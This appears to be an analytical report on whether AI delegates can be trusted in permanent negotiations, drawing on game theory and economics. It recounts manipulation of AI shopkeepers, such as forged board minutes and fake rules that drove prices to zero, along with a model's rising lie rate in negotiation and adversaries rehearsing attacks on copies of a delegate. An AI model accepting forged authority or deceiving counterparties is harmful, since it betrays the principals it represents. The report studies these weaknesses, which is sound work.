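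In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such agreements and concluded that they are pervasive. People sometimes accepted the worse outcome even after realising that their interests matched.

A dishonest counterparty can exploit the fixed-pie error by pretending to oppose something it wants, then "conceding" it in return for something else. A negotiator who already expects opposed interests has little reason to doubt the pretence. Ord raised a closely related problem about moral trade, in which one side gets something in return for promising to do what it would have done anyway.

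People also judge terms by who proposed them. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger showed people an arms-reduction proposal. Of those who thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% said it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had proposed it, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet side. Some of that suspicion is sensible, since governments rarely propose terms that hurt them. But US Congressman Floyd Spence reasoned that any nuclear arms treaty the Russians would accept could not be good for the United States, which would rule out any bargaining zone.

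Diplomats might avoid some of these errors because they usually work in delegations. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profits rose when at least one side was a team, and that teams were better than individuals at discovering shared interests. Teams also expected an advantage over solo negotiators, but the results did not support this. A delegation may therefore help both sides find a better deal without protecting its own side from a skilled opponent.

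There is little evidence on experienced diplomats. The political scientist Brad LeVeck co-authored the first laboratory bargaining study of people who make real international decisions, according to UC Merced's *Study: Real-World Negotiators Bargain More Fairly*. The participants, who included former members of Congress and top cabinet officials, played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and both get nothing if the other refuses. More experienced negotiators tended to offer more than students and online players did. That may reflect fairness or good judgment about what others will reject. But the game consists of one offer and one answer, so it doesn't test how negotiators handle the bluffing and pressure of treaty talks.

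### A delegate the other side can copy

A counterparty that can practise on its own copy of a publicly available model has a large advantage over one that faces a diplomat. Suppose that only one in a thousand possible approaches would trick a particular delegate into a terrible concession. Against a diplomat, the counterparty gets perhaps one serious attempt, and its chance of success is 0.1%. If it has practised on a copy of an AI delegate, its chance of having found at least one approach that works is

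$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the share of approaches that work and *n* is the number it tries. With *p* at 0.001 and 3,000 rehearsals, that comes to about 95%.

A trick that works in rehearsal might still fail in the actual negotiation, because the delegate's private instructions will differ from those in the rehearsals and the same model can respond differently to the same message. A principal can make rehearsal harder by training a private version or concealing which model it will send. But the counterparty may learn a lot from the delegate's first few messages, and an ordinary commercial model with new instructions probably still behaves in many of the same ways.

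Copies also share their flaws. Suppose 100 groups each send a different person to the talks, and each person has a separate 5% chance of falling for some trick. About five groups would lose out, and the chance that all of them would is practically zero. If they all send copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has the flaw, the expected number of losers is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every group loses at once. That would be much worse in a permanent settlement, because no group would have enough bargaining power left to help the others. People share weaknesses too, as the fixed-pie experiments show, but they vary much more than copies of a model do.

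The newsroom shop mentioned earlier shows on a small scale what determined people can do to an AI. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let nearly 70 journalists bargain with a Claude-run shop, according to the paper's account republished by To Vima. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine. Another cited a fake company rule, and the AI cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt. A second version, with a newer model and an AI supervisor, resisted for a while, until a reporter produced forged board minutes, both AIs accepted them, and everything became free again.

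Anthropic noted that the supervisor had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which makes sense because both ran on the same model. The company suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, since the AI made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The model also had fewer guardrails than the version Anthropic offers to customers, and the journalists had nothing to lose. The experiment had no human shopkeeper for comparison, though it is hard to imagine one making everything free because of the forged board minutes.

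### What a principal can do with an AI that it can't do with a diplomat

The principal can rehearse too. If its AI delegate never fails in 3,000 hostile practice negotiations, the principal can be about 95% confident that the failure rate against those tactics is below 0.1%. It can also replay a negotiation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with whole markets in Project Deal. This isn't possible with a human diplomat, who would remember the first negotiation.

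These tests cover only the tactics that somebody thought to try, and the counterparty needs to find just one that they missed. If the principal must choose a delegate months before the talks and the counterparty knows the choice, the counterparty can keep searching for weaknesses after the principal has stopped. A principal that can change its delegate until the last moment is much safer, but it will have had less time to test the version it sends.

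When testing reveals a flaw, the principal can fix every copy of the AI at once. After employees talked an early version of the AI running the office shop into selling at a loss, Anthropic moved it to newer models, gave it better tools, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with losses became rare, partly because employees grew tired of asking for discounts. But they soon found other tricks. One employee convinced the AI, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the AI supervisor, and the AI ended up announcing that the colleague was now the chief executive.

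A fix can also cause new problems. In PieArena, planning helped GPT-4.1 create more surplus in the consultant case, but in talks with other models its lie rate rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. It also accepted terms worse than walking away about 7% of the time, up from about 2%. A principal that checked only the average deal could have missed both problems.

A counterparty can offer a diplomat a well-paid job after the talks, threaten her family, or blackmail her. She may also give way because she is exhausted or wants to go home with a signed treaty. An AI delegate has none of these weaknesses, although its training may make it similarly eager to close a deal. Its engineers, however, can be bribed or threatened, and someone who corrupts one of them might be able to alter the AI itself. Human delegations have also had security failures, including intercepted instructions, so the comparison should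 be between whole organisations, each with people who can be corrupted.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment has put expert diplomats and AI delegates through the same high-stakes negotiation with skilled adversaries trying to exploit both. PieArena tested students and models on the same cases, but little was at stake and neither side had weeks to study the other. The newsroom had many hostile people but no human delegate to compare with the AI, and LeVeck's study tested experienced officials but no AI.

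A useful experiment might give retired diplomats and AI delegates the same simulated treaty to negotiate, with private values so that researchers can score the result. Each delegate would face some honest opponents and some who had spent weeks preparing to manipulate them. The hostile teams would get the diplomats' past speeches and negotiating records, and a working copy of the AI. Researchers could then measure exploitability directly by comparing how much worse each delegate's terms were in the hostile talks than in the honest ones.

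Such a test would be expensive, and it could not reproduce the pressure of a bargain that nobody can reopen, though large cash prizes would help a little. It would need enough negotiations to detect rare disasters, since a delegate that does slightly better on average but signs away everything once in 200 talks would be a poor choice for a permanent settlement. Researchers could run an AI 200 times in an afternoon but would struggle to recruit 200 experienced diplomats.

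## Signing now, waiting, or not signing

A principal that trusts neither its diplomats nor its AI could put off the talks or refuse to sign. That would avoid a bad permanent deal, but the principal might also lose a good one or end up fighting over resources that the parties could have shared. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about forests and factories.

### What an irreversible choice has to repay

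In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. They argued that an irreversible choice must look better on present estimates by enough to make up for the lost chance to learn something that would have changed the decision. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

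The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest that someone could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain very valuable genetic information or nothing special. Here is the same choice with invented numbers:

| Choice | This period | Next period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 40 | 100 | 140 |
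| Preserve for good | 20 | 30% chance of 300, 70% chance of 10 | 117 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 30% chance of 300, 70% chance of 100 | 180 |

If the owner had to decide for good today, clearing would win by 140 to 117. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 180. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as

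$$E[\max(F,D)]-\max(E[F],E[D])$$

where *F* and *D* are next period's values of the forest and the farmland, and *E* means the expected value. In the example, that is 160 − 100 = 60. Waiting also costs 20 in lost income this period, so the owner comes out 40 ahead. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the same test to business investment: a firm should commit only when deferring would cost more than the information is worth.

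The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But it can be zero, because delay gains nothing if the missing information will never arrive, according to the OECD chapter. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, but sometimes people learn only by trying something.

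Estimates of option value vary a lot. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to learn more for a year before committing was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

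Before signing a value bargain, a group might discover that distant resources are far more useful than it thought, that it rejects its moral views after reflecting on them, or that its delegate has a flaw the counterparty already knows about. The chance of learning such things favours waiting, provided that the deal will still be available.

### Deals that need ignorance

Forethought argues that some deals will not be available later. A homeowner can insure a house before lightning strikes but not after, because the deal depends on neither side knowing what will happen. Likewise, two powers that both fear losing a race might agree to share the prize, but once one has won, it has little reason to share.

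The idea goes back at least to Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which showed that a group of risk-averse traders might pay an outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. The news would make some of them rich and others poor before they could insure one another. Hirshleifer adds that information can still be worthwhile if it helps people invest better. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models both effects together and identifies conditions under which free and accurate public information does harm.

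Hirshleifer also showed that someone who learns the outcome privately can profit at everyone else's expense. An early deal is fair only if all parties are equally ignorant of the outcome. For example, a power that has secretly learned it is losing the race would gladly accept an even split.

### Working through the US–China example

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

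Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 100 units to 1,000 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In other words, value rises with the logarithm of resources. The race is then worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}(10{,}000)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}(1)=2=\log_{10}(100)$$

so each country would be equally happy with a guaranteed 100 units, which is the square root of 10,000 × 1. The average result of racing is about 5,000 units, but an even chance of ending up with almost nothing makes the race worth far less than that to a country with these values.

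Each country's reservation point is therefore 100. The bargaining zone runs from 100 to 9,900, and the surplus is 9,800 units. Forethought uses these figures to argue for early deals and does not apply them to weak delegates, so what follows about delegates is this report's inference from those figures.

Suppose the American delegate is badly out-bargained and gets 101 units, 98% less than the even share of 5,000. Its principal still prefers the deal to the race. A group in this position could truthfully say that it gained from a settlement that left it with about 1% of the future. It also has no obvious point at which to end the talks, because every offer from 5,000 down to 101 is better than no deal.

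Less extreme losses look surprisingly tolerable. One way to judge a deal is to find the chance of winning the race that would be equally good. The last column shows that chance for a party that values resources linearly, so that each extra unit matters as much as the one before.

| Units secured | Equally good chance of winning, logarithmic value | Equally good chance of winning, linear value |
|---|---|---|
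| 5,000 | 92% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 85% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |

A country with logarithmic values that gets only 1,000 units, a fifth of its even share, is still as well off as if its chance of winning the race had risen from 50% to 75%. For that country, a badly negotiated permanent deal would be much better than no deal.

This depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If the winner of the race got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side's reservation point would be 3,000, and a delegate could lose up to 40% of the even share before its principal preferred to race. A counterparty therefore benefits from making the alternative to a deal sound as bad as possible.

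Lying to a delegate about its side's odds of winning would work too, as it could against the ecologists' delegate in Tomasik's example. If a country's chance of winning is *p*, its reservation point in the original example is 10 to the power of 4*p*. A delegate that believes its side has a 25% chance instead of 50% would therefore accept anything over 10 units, a tenth of what its principal should demand.

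### Who has most to lose from a weak delegate

For a party with linear values, the race is worth half of 10,000 plus half of 1, or 5,000.5 units. An even split is worth 5,000, half a unit less. Two such parties would have no reason to divide the resources in advance, at least in this simple example, where fighting destroys nothing.

If one side has linear values and the other logarithmic, they can still make a deal. The linear side needs at least 5,000.5 units and the logarithmic side needs at least 100. As long as the linear side's delegate knows when to walk away, it will get more than half of everything, however badly it negotiates. The logarithmic side, which fears losing the race more, can get at most 4,999.5 and might get only 100 if its delegate is weak.

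Even an excellent delegate could not fully make up for this. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) describes earlier results showing that risk aversion is a disadvantage when the outcomes being bargained over are certain. Those results use John Nash's standard prediction that the parties will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over no deal. In the mixed case, this prediction gives the logarithmic side about 1,380 units and the linear side about 8,620. A principal that received 1,380 units might blame its delegate when the cause was its own risk aversion.

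A counterparty can exploit this by pretending to have linear values. It would then seem to need 5,000.5 units when it would accept 100, and its claim to care equally about every galaxy would be very hard to check.

Roth and Rothblum found that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A treaty that requires one side to disarm and trust the other carries that risk. A cautious party may get better terms because it would refuse anything less.

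Linear parties have their own reason to want a good delegate. Dropping from 5,000 units to 2,500 is as bad for a linear party as losing 25 percentage points of its chance of winning, compared with about 7 for a logarithmic party. A group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible would be worse off with every unit its delegate gave away, even though it runs less risk of ending up with a very small share.

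### How waiting changes the terms

As it becomes clearer who will win the race, there is less to gain from sharing. Forethought calculates the surplus for different odds:

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

Suppose the odds are even today, and by next year one side will have a 90% chance, though nobody knows which. Waiting would cut the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side pulled ahead. The weaker side's reservation point would fall from 100 units to about 2.5, so that side would have less protection against a bad delegate.

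Forethought shows that waiting does not help on average, even when one side is far ahead and the odds might even out again. Suppose the US has a 90% chance of winning today. News might lower that to 80%, raising the surplus from 6,016 to about 8,400, or settle the race, leaving nothing to share. If the two are equally likely, the expected surplus from waiting is about 4,200, less than today's. The leading side may want to hold out, but the other side could offer it a larger share to sign now.

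Real negotiators may not be so sensible. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models states that first bargain over an agreement and then face repeated temptations to break it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation makes cheating less attractive. But good terms also matter more, so each state has a reason to delay in the hope that the other will give in. A permanent bargain is the extreme case. Two stubborn delegates might hold out until nothing was left to divide, while a delegate in a hurry to close would give in first.

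Research on climate treaties is less favourable to early signing. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, describe earlier models in which countries that are indifferent to risk usually do better by forming a treaty before they know how much damage to expect. When Ulph and colleagues made the countries strongly risk-averse, the countries usually did better by learning first. *The role of uncertainty and learning*, another paper on climate agreements, argues that ignorance helps cooperation only in exceptional conditions.

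This seems to contradict the US–China example, where risk aversion is the reason to sign early. But every country in the climate model faces the same damage, so no country can insure another, whereas in the race one side's loss is the other's gain, so they can insure each other by sharing. Value bargains would probably involve both kinds of uncertainty, which is a reason to settle early who gets what and to wait before deciding what anyone may do with it. Forethought suggests similarly limiting early deals to ownership and leaving use for later.

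Waiting might also sacrifice less than the example implies. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested that some agents could reflect afterwards and compensate the losers as if everyone had bought insurance. That would be good, but a group that expects to lose would be relying on the winner to compensate it without having agreed to. A reader of the same summary on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather see the US and China agree not to build superintelligent AI until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. If the two countries could enforce that, it would slow the race that makes the odds diverge and give them more time to learn before dividing anything.

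### A rule for deciding when to sign

None of these papers gives a rule for a principal with an exploitable delegate, but their arguments can be combined into one with four inputs:

- *g* is the principal's part of the surplus, meaning what it would gain over no deal if its delegate were as good as the counterparty's.
- *ℓ* is the amount it should expect to lose to exploitation.
- *v* is the value of waiting, meaning how much better the deal would be on average if the principal first learned more or improved its delegate. This includes the chance to refuse terms that turn out to be bad.
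- *h* is the chance that the deal disappears during the wait.

Signing now is worth *g* − *ℓ*. Waiting is worth (1 − *h*)(*g* − *ℓ* + *v*). If *g* − *ℓ* is positive, the principal should therefore sign now when

$$h\,(g-\ell)>(1-h)\,v$$

If *g* − *ℓ* is zero or negative, it should not sign on those terms. It can wait if there is a realistic prospect of better ones.

Measured in percentage points of its chance of winning, an even split is worth about 92.5 to the country with logarithmic values and the race is worth 50, so *g* is 42.5. If the country expects its delegate to secure only 1,000 units, *ℓ* is 17.5, and signing gains 25 points. If waiting a year would improve the deal by 5 points, the country should sign now when the chance of losing the deal during that year is more than one in six. With a delegate that could secure the even split, the threshold would be about one in ten.

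Whether the country should sign now or wait can depend on how quickly the opportunity disappears. If the deal has a 2% risk of collapsing each month, waiting a year carries a risk of about 22%, and the country should sign now. If it could learn just as much in six months, the risk would be only 11%, and it should wait. If the deal would shrink rather than vanish, *v* is lower and may be negative.

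A weak delegate therefore makes the present deal less valuable, and makes waiting more valuable if the principal can use the time to test or replace the delegate. Waiting helps only if the principal will end up better informed or better represented, a condition that *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also stresses.

The input *ℓ* is the hardest to estimate because the existing experiments involve ordinary purchases and classroom cases. The estimate also has to allow for rare disasters. A delegate that usually secures the even split but signs for 1 unit one time in ten has an expected loss of about 9 points. A delegate that always settles for 2,500 has a smaller expected loss, even though it would do worse in nine tests out of ten.

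The calculation also assumes the deal will hold. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once it suited them. If an even split had a 50% chance of collapsing back into the original race, its value would fall from 92.5 to about 71, or lower if the country had disarmed in the meantime.

### Successors and outsiders

The US might regret signing for 5,000 units if it later learned that it would have won the race, but that alone would not make signing a mistake, any more than buying fire insurance is a mistake if the house never burns down. Forethought is more worried about people discovering that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time. It points to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar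 with shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

Later generations might also want different things. Suppose a country with logarithmic values signs for 1,000 units, which it considers as good as a 75% chance of winning. If its successors come to value resources linearly, they will consider the same deal no better than a 10% chance. The even split is much safer because it is excellent under logarithmic values and only half a unit short under linear ones. A principal that is unsure what its successors will value should therefore worry more about exploitation than it would based on its present values alone.

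Still, wiser successors might not always have wanted their predecessors to wait. If the country refuses to sign and then loses the race, the successors inherit 1 unit and can't get more. Forethought proposes limiting the damage with caps on how much anyone can sign away, clauses that void badly reasoned deals, and renegotiation in stages.

People outside the deal can object too, because about four-fifths of humanity live in neither the US nor China, and the example divides all 10,000 units without them. Forethought's basic case for early agreements is that everyone involved expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. Outsiders might do just as badly if one country won everything, and Forethought argues that two powers would at least leave more room for different ways of life than one would. But two powers that had agreed to enforce a division together might be harder for everyone else to challenge.

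The rule above counts only the principal's gains, so it would allow a deal that made both sides richer at the expense of someone absent. Delegates seeking agreement have a strong incentive to find such deals, because the easiest concessions to make are those that take nothing from either principal. An absent country can at least protest, but future people and wild animals can't. They may depend entirely on a group that chose to bargain for them and on whichever delegate it sent.

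## How a small bargaining disadvantage can become a small share of the future

If one group's delegates are always slightly easier to manipulate than another's, the group might end up with slightly less than half of the future, or with almost none of it. The outcome depends on whether each bad deal loses the group part of the gain from that deal, part of everything it owns, or some of its future growth, because these losses build up in very different ways.

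### Losses that stay in proportion

Suppose that two groups, A and B, divide everything once. Nash's formula for bargaining has a version with unequal weights, in which the parties choose the amount *x* for A that maximises

$$(x-d_A)^{\alpha}\,(T-x-d_B)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *T* is the total, *d* is what each side would get with no deal, and *α* is A's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The weight can stand for anything that gives one side an edge, including a more skilful or more patient delegate. If every unit matters as much as the one before, the solution is

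$$x=d_A+\alpha\,(T-d_A-d_B)$$

so A gets its no-deal amount plus a fraction *α* of the surplus.

Suppose two groups are dividing 100 units, and each would get 20 with no deal. With equal bargaining weights, each gets 50. If group A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45, it gets 47. Even with a weight of zero it gets 20, as long as its delegate refuses anything worse than no deal. In the US–China example, where value rises with the logarithm of resources, the weaker side gets about 4,200 units instead of 5,000 if its weight is 0.4, and about 2,500 if its weight is 0.2.

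A principal with a weaker delegate loses (½ − *α*) times the surplus, so exploitation does the most damage where the groups have the most to gain from a deal. Two groups with linear values may have little to gain from a deal, and so little to lose from exploitation. Forethought notes that worshippers who want the same resources for different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The shares of two such groups would depend mostly on what each could get without a deal.

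Now suppose the groups make 100 separate deals, each dividing a new surplus of 100 units, and the weaker side gets 49 every time. Its losses relative to an even split add up to 100 units, but they don't compound, so its share of everything they have divided is still 49%.

Luck matters less over many deals. Suppose the weaker side loses an average of 1 unit per deal, and chance typically moves each result by about 10 units in either direction. In a single deal, the weaker side would still get more than an even split about 46% of the time. Over 10,000 deals, it should expect to lose 10,000 units, while chance would typically move the total by only about 1,000, so it would almost certainly come out behind. The long record would at least make the disadvantage easier to detect.

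### Losses that compound

The result is very different if each round costs the weaker side a fraction *r* of everything it holds, and the other side gains what it loses. From an equal start, the weaker side's share after *n* rounds is

$$s_n=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^n$$

If one side starts with half the resources and loses 2% of what it has left to the other side each round, its share falls to about 25% after 35 rounds and 7% after 100. If the lost resources were wasted instead of going to the other side, its share after 100 rounds would be about 12%.

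Slower growth also compounds. If two groups start with equal holdings and grow at yearly rates *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub>, A's share after *n* years is

$$s_n=\frac{(1+g_A)^n}{(1+g_A)^n+(1+g_B)^n}$$

Growth of 3.0% against 3.1% hardly matters for a century, but after 1,000 years it turns equal holdings into about 27% and 73%.

| What the weaker side loses | Share after 35 rounds or years | After 100 | After 1,000 |
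|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in each separate 100-unit deal | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 2% of its holdings each round | 25% | 7% | Less than a billionth |
| 0.1 percentage points of growth each year | 49% | 48% | 27% |

The slower-growing group would still be about seven trillion times richer than when it started. But 3% growth cannot last, because after 10,000 years each original unit would have become more units than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once groups have claimed everything within reach, one can gain resources only if another loses them, and a group's share matters more than its growth rate.

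Faster growth could also favour groups with better values. Forethought points out that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth might rise without any bargaining. But this takes time. If the major decisions are made early and persist, these people will have to bargain with whatever wealth they have then.

In the shopping experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with weak delegates paid roughly 2% more for an item. This would match the 2% in the table, which is a share of a group's total wealth, only if the group spent all its wealth in every round. A group that spends 5% of its wealth each year on negotiated purchases and overpays by 2% loses about 0.1% of its wealth a year, so it grows at, for example, 3.0% instead of 3.1%. Its share would take about 1,000 years to fall to 27%, and few bargaining disadvantages are likely to last that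 long.

The same 2% can also understate the damage in a single division. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer won an average discount of 6.1% from the retail price, while a buyer using GPT-3.5 won only 3.0%. The price rose by about 2%, but the buyer lost half the discount. If a delegate did that badly in a permanent division of the future, its principal could lose half of its gain from the deal at once.

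An ordinary voluntary deal cannot reduce what a principal already has as long as the delegate knows when to walk away, so holdings can shrink round after round only if something else goes wrong.

The delegate might sign deals that are worse than no deal. In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the most capable ones. Those contracts had known payoffs, so a delegate could check them with arithmetic, which would be much harder in a bargain over values. Still, better models seem likely to avoid much of this kind of loss.

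### Concessions that weaken the next position

Holdings can also shrink because whatever a party gives up makes the other side stronger in the next negotiation. The political scientist James Fearon modelled this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), using two states that bargain over territory. In each period of the basic game, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly and eliminates the loser. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so the division the states agree on in one period determines each side's odds of winning a war in the next.

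State 2 compares the two choices. If it fights now, it pays the cost of war but has its present odds of winning. If it accepts a slightly smaller territory, it has a period of peace, and it can still fight later at slightly worse odds. State 1 demands just enough to make these equally attractive. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and state 2 values each unit of territory equally, state 1's share grows by the same amount each period:

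$$x_t=x_{t-1}+c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

Here *c* is the cost of war to state 2, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much state 2 values the next period relative to the present one. Suppose the cost of war equals the value of controlling all the territory for one period (*c* = 1), and *δ* is 0.9. State 1 then gains 1% of the territory in each period. If the two states start with equal shares, state 2 disappears after 50 periods, and no war is fought.

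If the territory had no effect on military power, state 1's share would rise by *c*(1 − *δ*) at once and then stay there. With the same numbers, state 2 would lose 10% of the total in the first period and nothing afterwards. When territory does affect power, state 2 resists large concessions more firmly because it knows they will lead to further losses. It gives up only 1% at a time, but state 1 never stops demanding more.

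Fearon calls this process "salami tactics", a phrase from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state can't credibly threaten war over one small concession, so it makes sense for the state to give in each time, even though the concessions together eventually eliminate it.

The states in this model know everything relevant, so nobody deceives state 2. A delegate that the other side can manipulate would probably do worse. If state 1 convinced state 2's delegate that war would cost twice as much as it really would, the formula implies that the delegate would give up slices twice as large, and state 2 would last 25 periods instead of 50. Impatience would have an even larger effect, since a delegate that valued the next period at 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give up slices four times as large.

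Whether concessions lead to elimination depends largely on how strongly a change in territory affects the odds of winning. If a little extra territory brings a large military advantage, which Fearon calls offence dominance, the state that starts out larger generally takes most or all of the other's territory. If extra territory brings only a small advantage (defence dominance), the concessions shrink and the division stabilises. If the cost of war and the states' patience stay the same but the odds respond half as strongly to territory, the division moves towards 70–30 in favour of the state making the offers, almost regardless of where it began. As the states put more weight on the future, the stable division approaches an even split.

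War can break out in the model if one small concession would cause a sudden jump in power. Suppose a river protects two states from each other, and a state that holds both banks can easily conquer the other state. State 1 might promise not to exploit state 2's bank if state 2 handed it over. But state 1 would have a strong incentive to break the promise later, so state 2 might fight rather than concede anything. Both would be better off if state 1 could bind itself to its promise.

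A permanent treaty enforced by AI could provide that kind of binding promise. State 2 could then give up some territory without losing its protection against further demands, but it could not recover whatever its delegate had given away.

### Which pattern fits a cosmic settlement

When a settlement divides the reachable galaxies once and is effectively enforced, there are no later rounds in which losses could compound. If the weaker delegate gets 49% instead of 50%, its principal keeps 49% for as long as the settlement holds. That loss is modest as a share but can be very large in absolute terms. For example, one percentage point of a billion galaxies is ten million galaxies.

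Much of the skew might come from the years before the final talks. Groups would first bargain over computer chips, launch sites, alliances and military technology, which affect what each could get if those talks failed. The compounding models and Fearon's argument apply to these earlier deals.

To see how the two stages combine, suppose two groups must divide 100 units. If talks fail, a conflict destroys 40 units, and the groups split the other 60 in proportion to their power. With equal power, each group would get 30 units without a deal and 50 with an evenly negotiated one. Now suppose one group lost 2% of its power in each of 35 earlier rounds, leaving it with a quarter of the total. Without a deal, it would get 15 units and the other group would get 45. With a deal, an equally skilled delegate would get it 35 units, and a weaker one with a bargaining weight of 0.4 would get it 31. The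 earlier bargains reduced the group's share by 15 units, while the weaker delegate at the final signing reduced it by only 4 more. A principal that reserved its best delegate for the final treaty might therefore prevent only the smaller loss.

Some settlements could also let the compounding continue. A treaty might divide control over the body that interprets it or the AI systems that enforce it, and a group that gave up a little of that control in one dispute would have less protection in the next. Regular renegotiation carries a similar risk if the terms under discussion affect each side's power. If groups instead only trade what they own after the division, and each can refuse any trade, competent delegates shouldn't lose what their principals already hold.

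Physical facts could matter as much as how the agreement is drafted. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, a group that has settled its share would be in something like Fearon's defence-dominant world, where small concessions don't lead to collapse. That would help less before anyone has arrived, when a small lead in launching probes could decide which group settles a system first and becomes its defender.

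### Threats against a delegate that gives way

A party can also give up part of what it holds to avoid a threatened harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. His reservation point gives him little protection, because Alice's threat has made refusing worse for him than it was before.

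A delegate's reputation affects whether such threats are worth making. Suppose Alice demands *D*, and Bob's delegate gives way with probability *q*. If it refuses, Alice must spend *k* to carry out the threat. She can expect to profit when

$$q>\frac{k}{D+k}$$

If she demands 10 units and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, she profits on average whenever the delegate gives way more than a third of the time. She would gain an average of 8.5 units per threat against a delegate that yields in 90% of cases, but lose an average of 2 against one that yields in 20%. If the delegate runs on a model she can copy, she may be able to measure how often it yields (*q*) before she threatens it.

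Giving in to a threat can be reasonable in a single case. If Bob would lose 30 from the threatened harm and Alice demands only 10, a delegate that considered only that threat would give in. But if Alice learns that the delegate always gives in, she has a reason to threaten Bob again. Giving up 2% of his holdings each round would produce the steep decline in the table, even if each concession was smaller than the harm it prevented.

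Forethought suspects that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to threaten others. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. On moral views that weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness, carrying out a few threats could also wipe out most of the future's value.

A delegate that never gives way would attract fewer threats from a rational counterparty, but it might end up in conflict with another delegate that also refuses to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both might lock in that demand, making agreement impossible. Lower demands make this less likely but also make a party easier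 to exploit.

The group's research agenda covers changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off than under its original strategy. One proposal is a surrogate goal. Bob could design his delegate to care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the display of a particular pattern, than about preventing the mistreatment of animals. Alice would then get more leverage from threatening to display the pattern, and no animals would suffer if she carried out the threat. The delegate would still make the same concessions, so a surrogate goal would reduce the harm from threats, but Bob would still lose resources to them.

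Even that may be hard to achieve. Alice might refuse to direct her threats at the new goal, fearing that Bob would demand more because he had less to lose if talks failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is still unclear when each party would choose to take part in such schemes, and it plans more research on that question.

### Whose share would shrink

Groups with less money are the most obvious candidates for a bargaining disadvantage. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines how power and wealth could be affected by differences in whether people can get an AI delegate, how good it is, and how many they can run. A rich group could pay for a stronger model, connect it to private databases, and have thousands of copies prepare in parallel. The benefit of extra copies may shrink quickly if they are all alike, but a rich group could also afford a more varied team.

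The effects could grow over time if better delegates win more wealth and that wealth buys better delegates. After Project Deal, Anthropic asked whether differences between delegates would compound existing inequalities. The project could not test this because its market ran for one week, and nobody had time to reinvest their gains.

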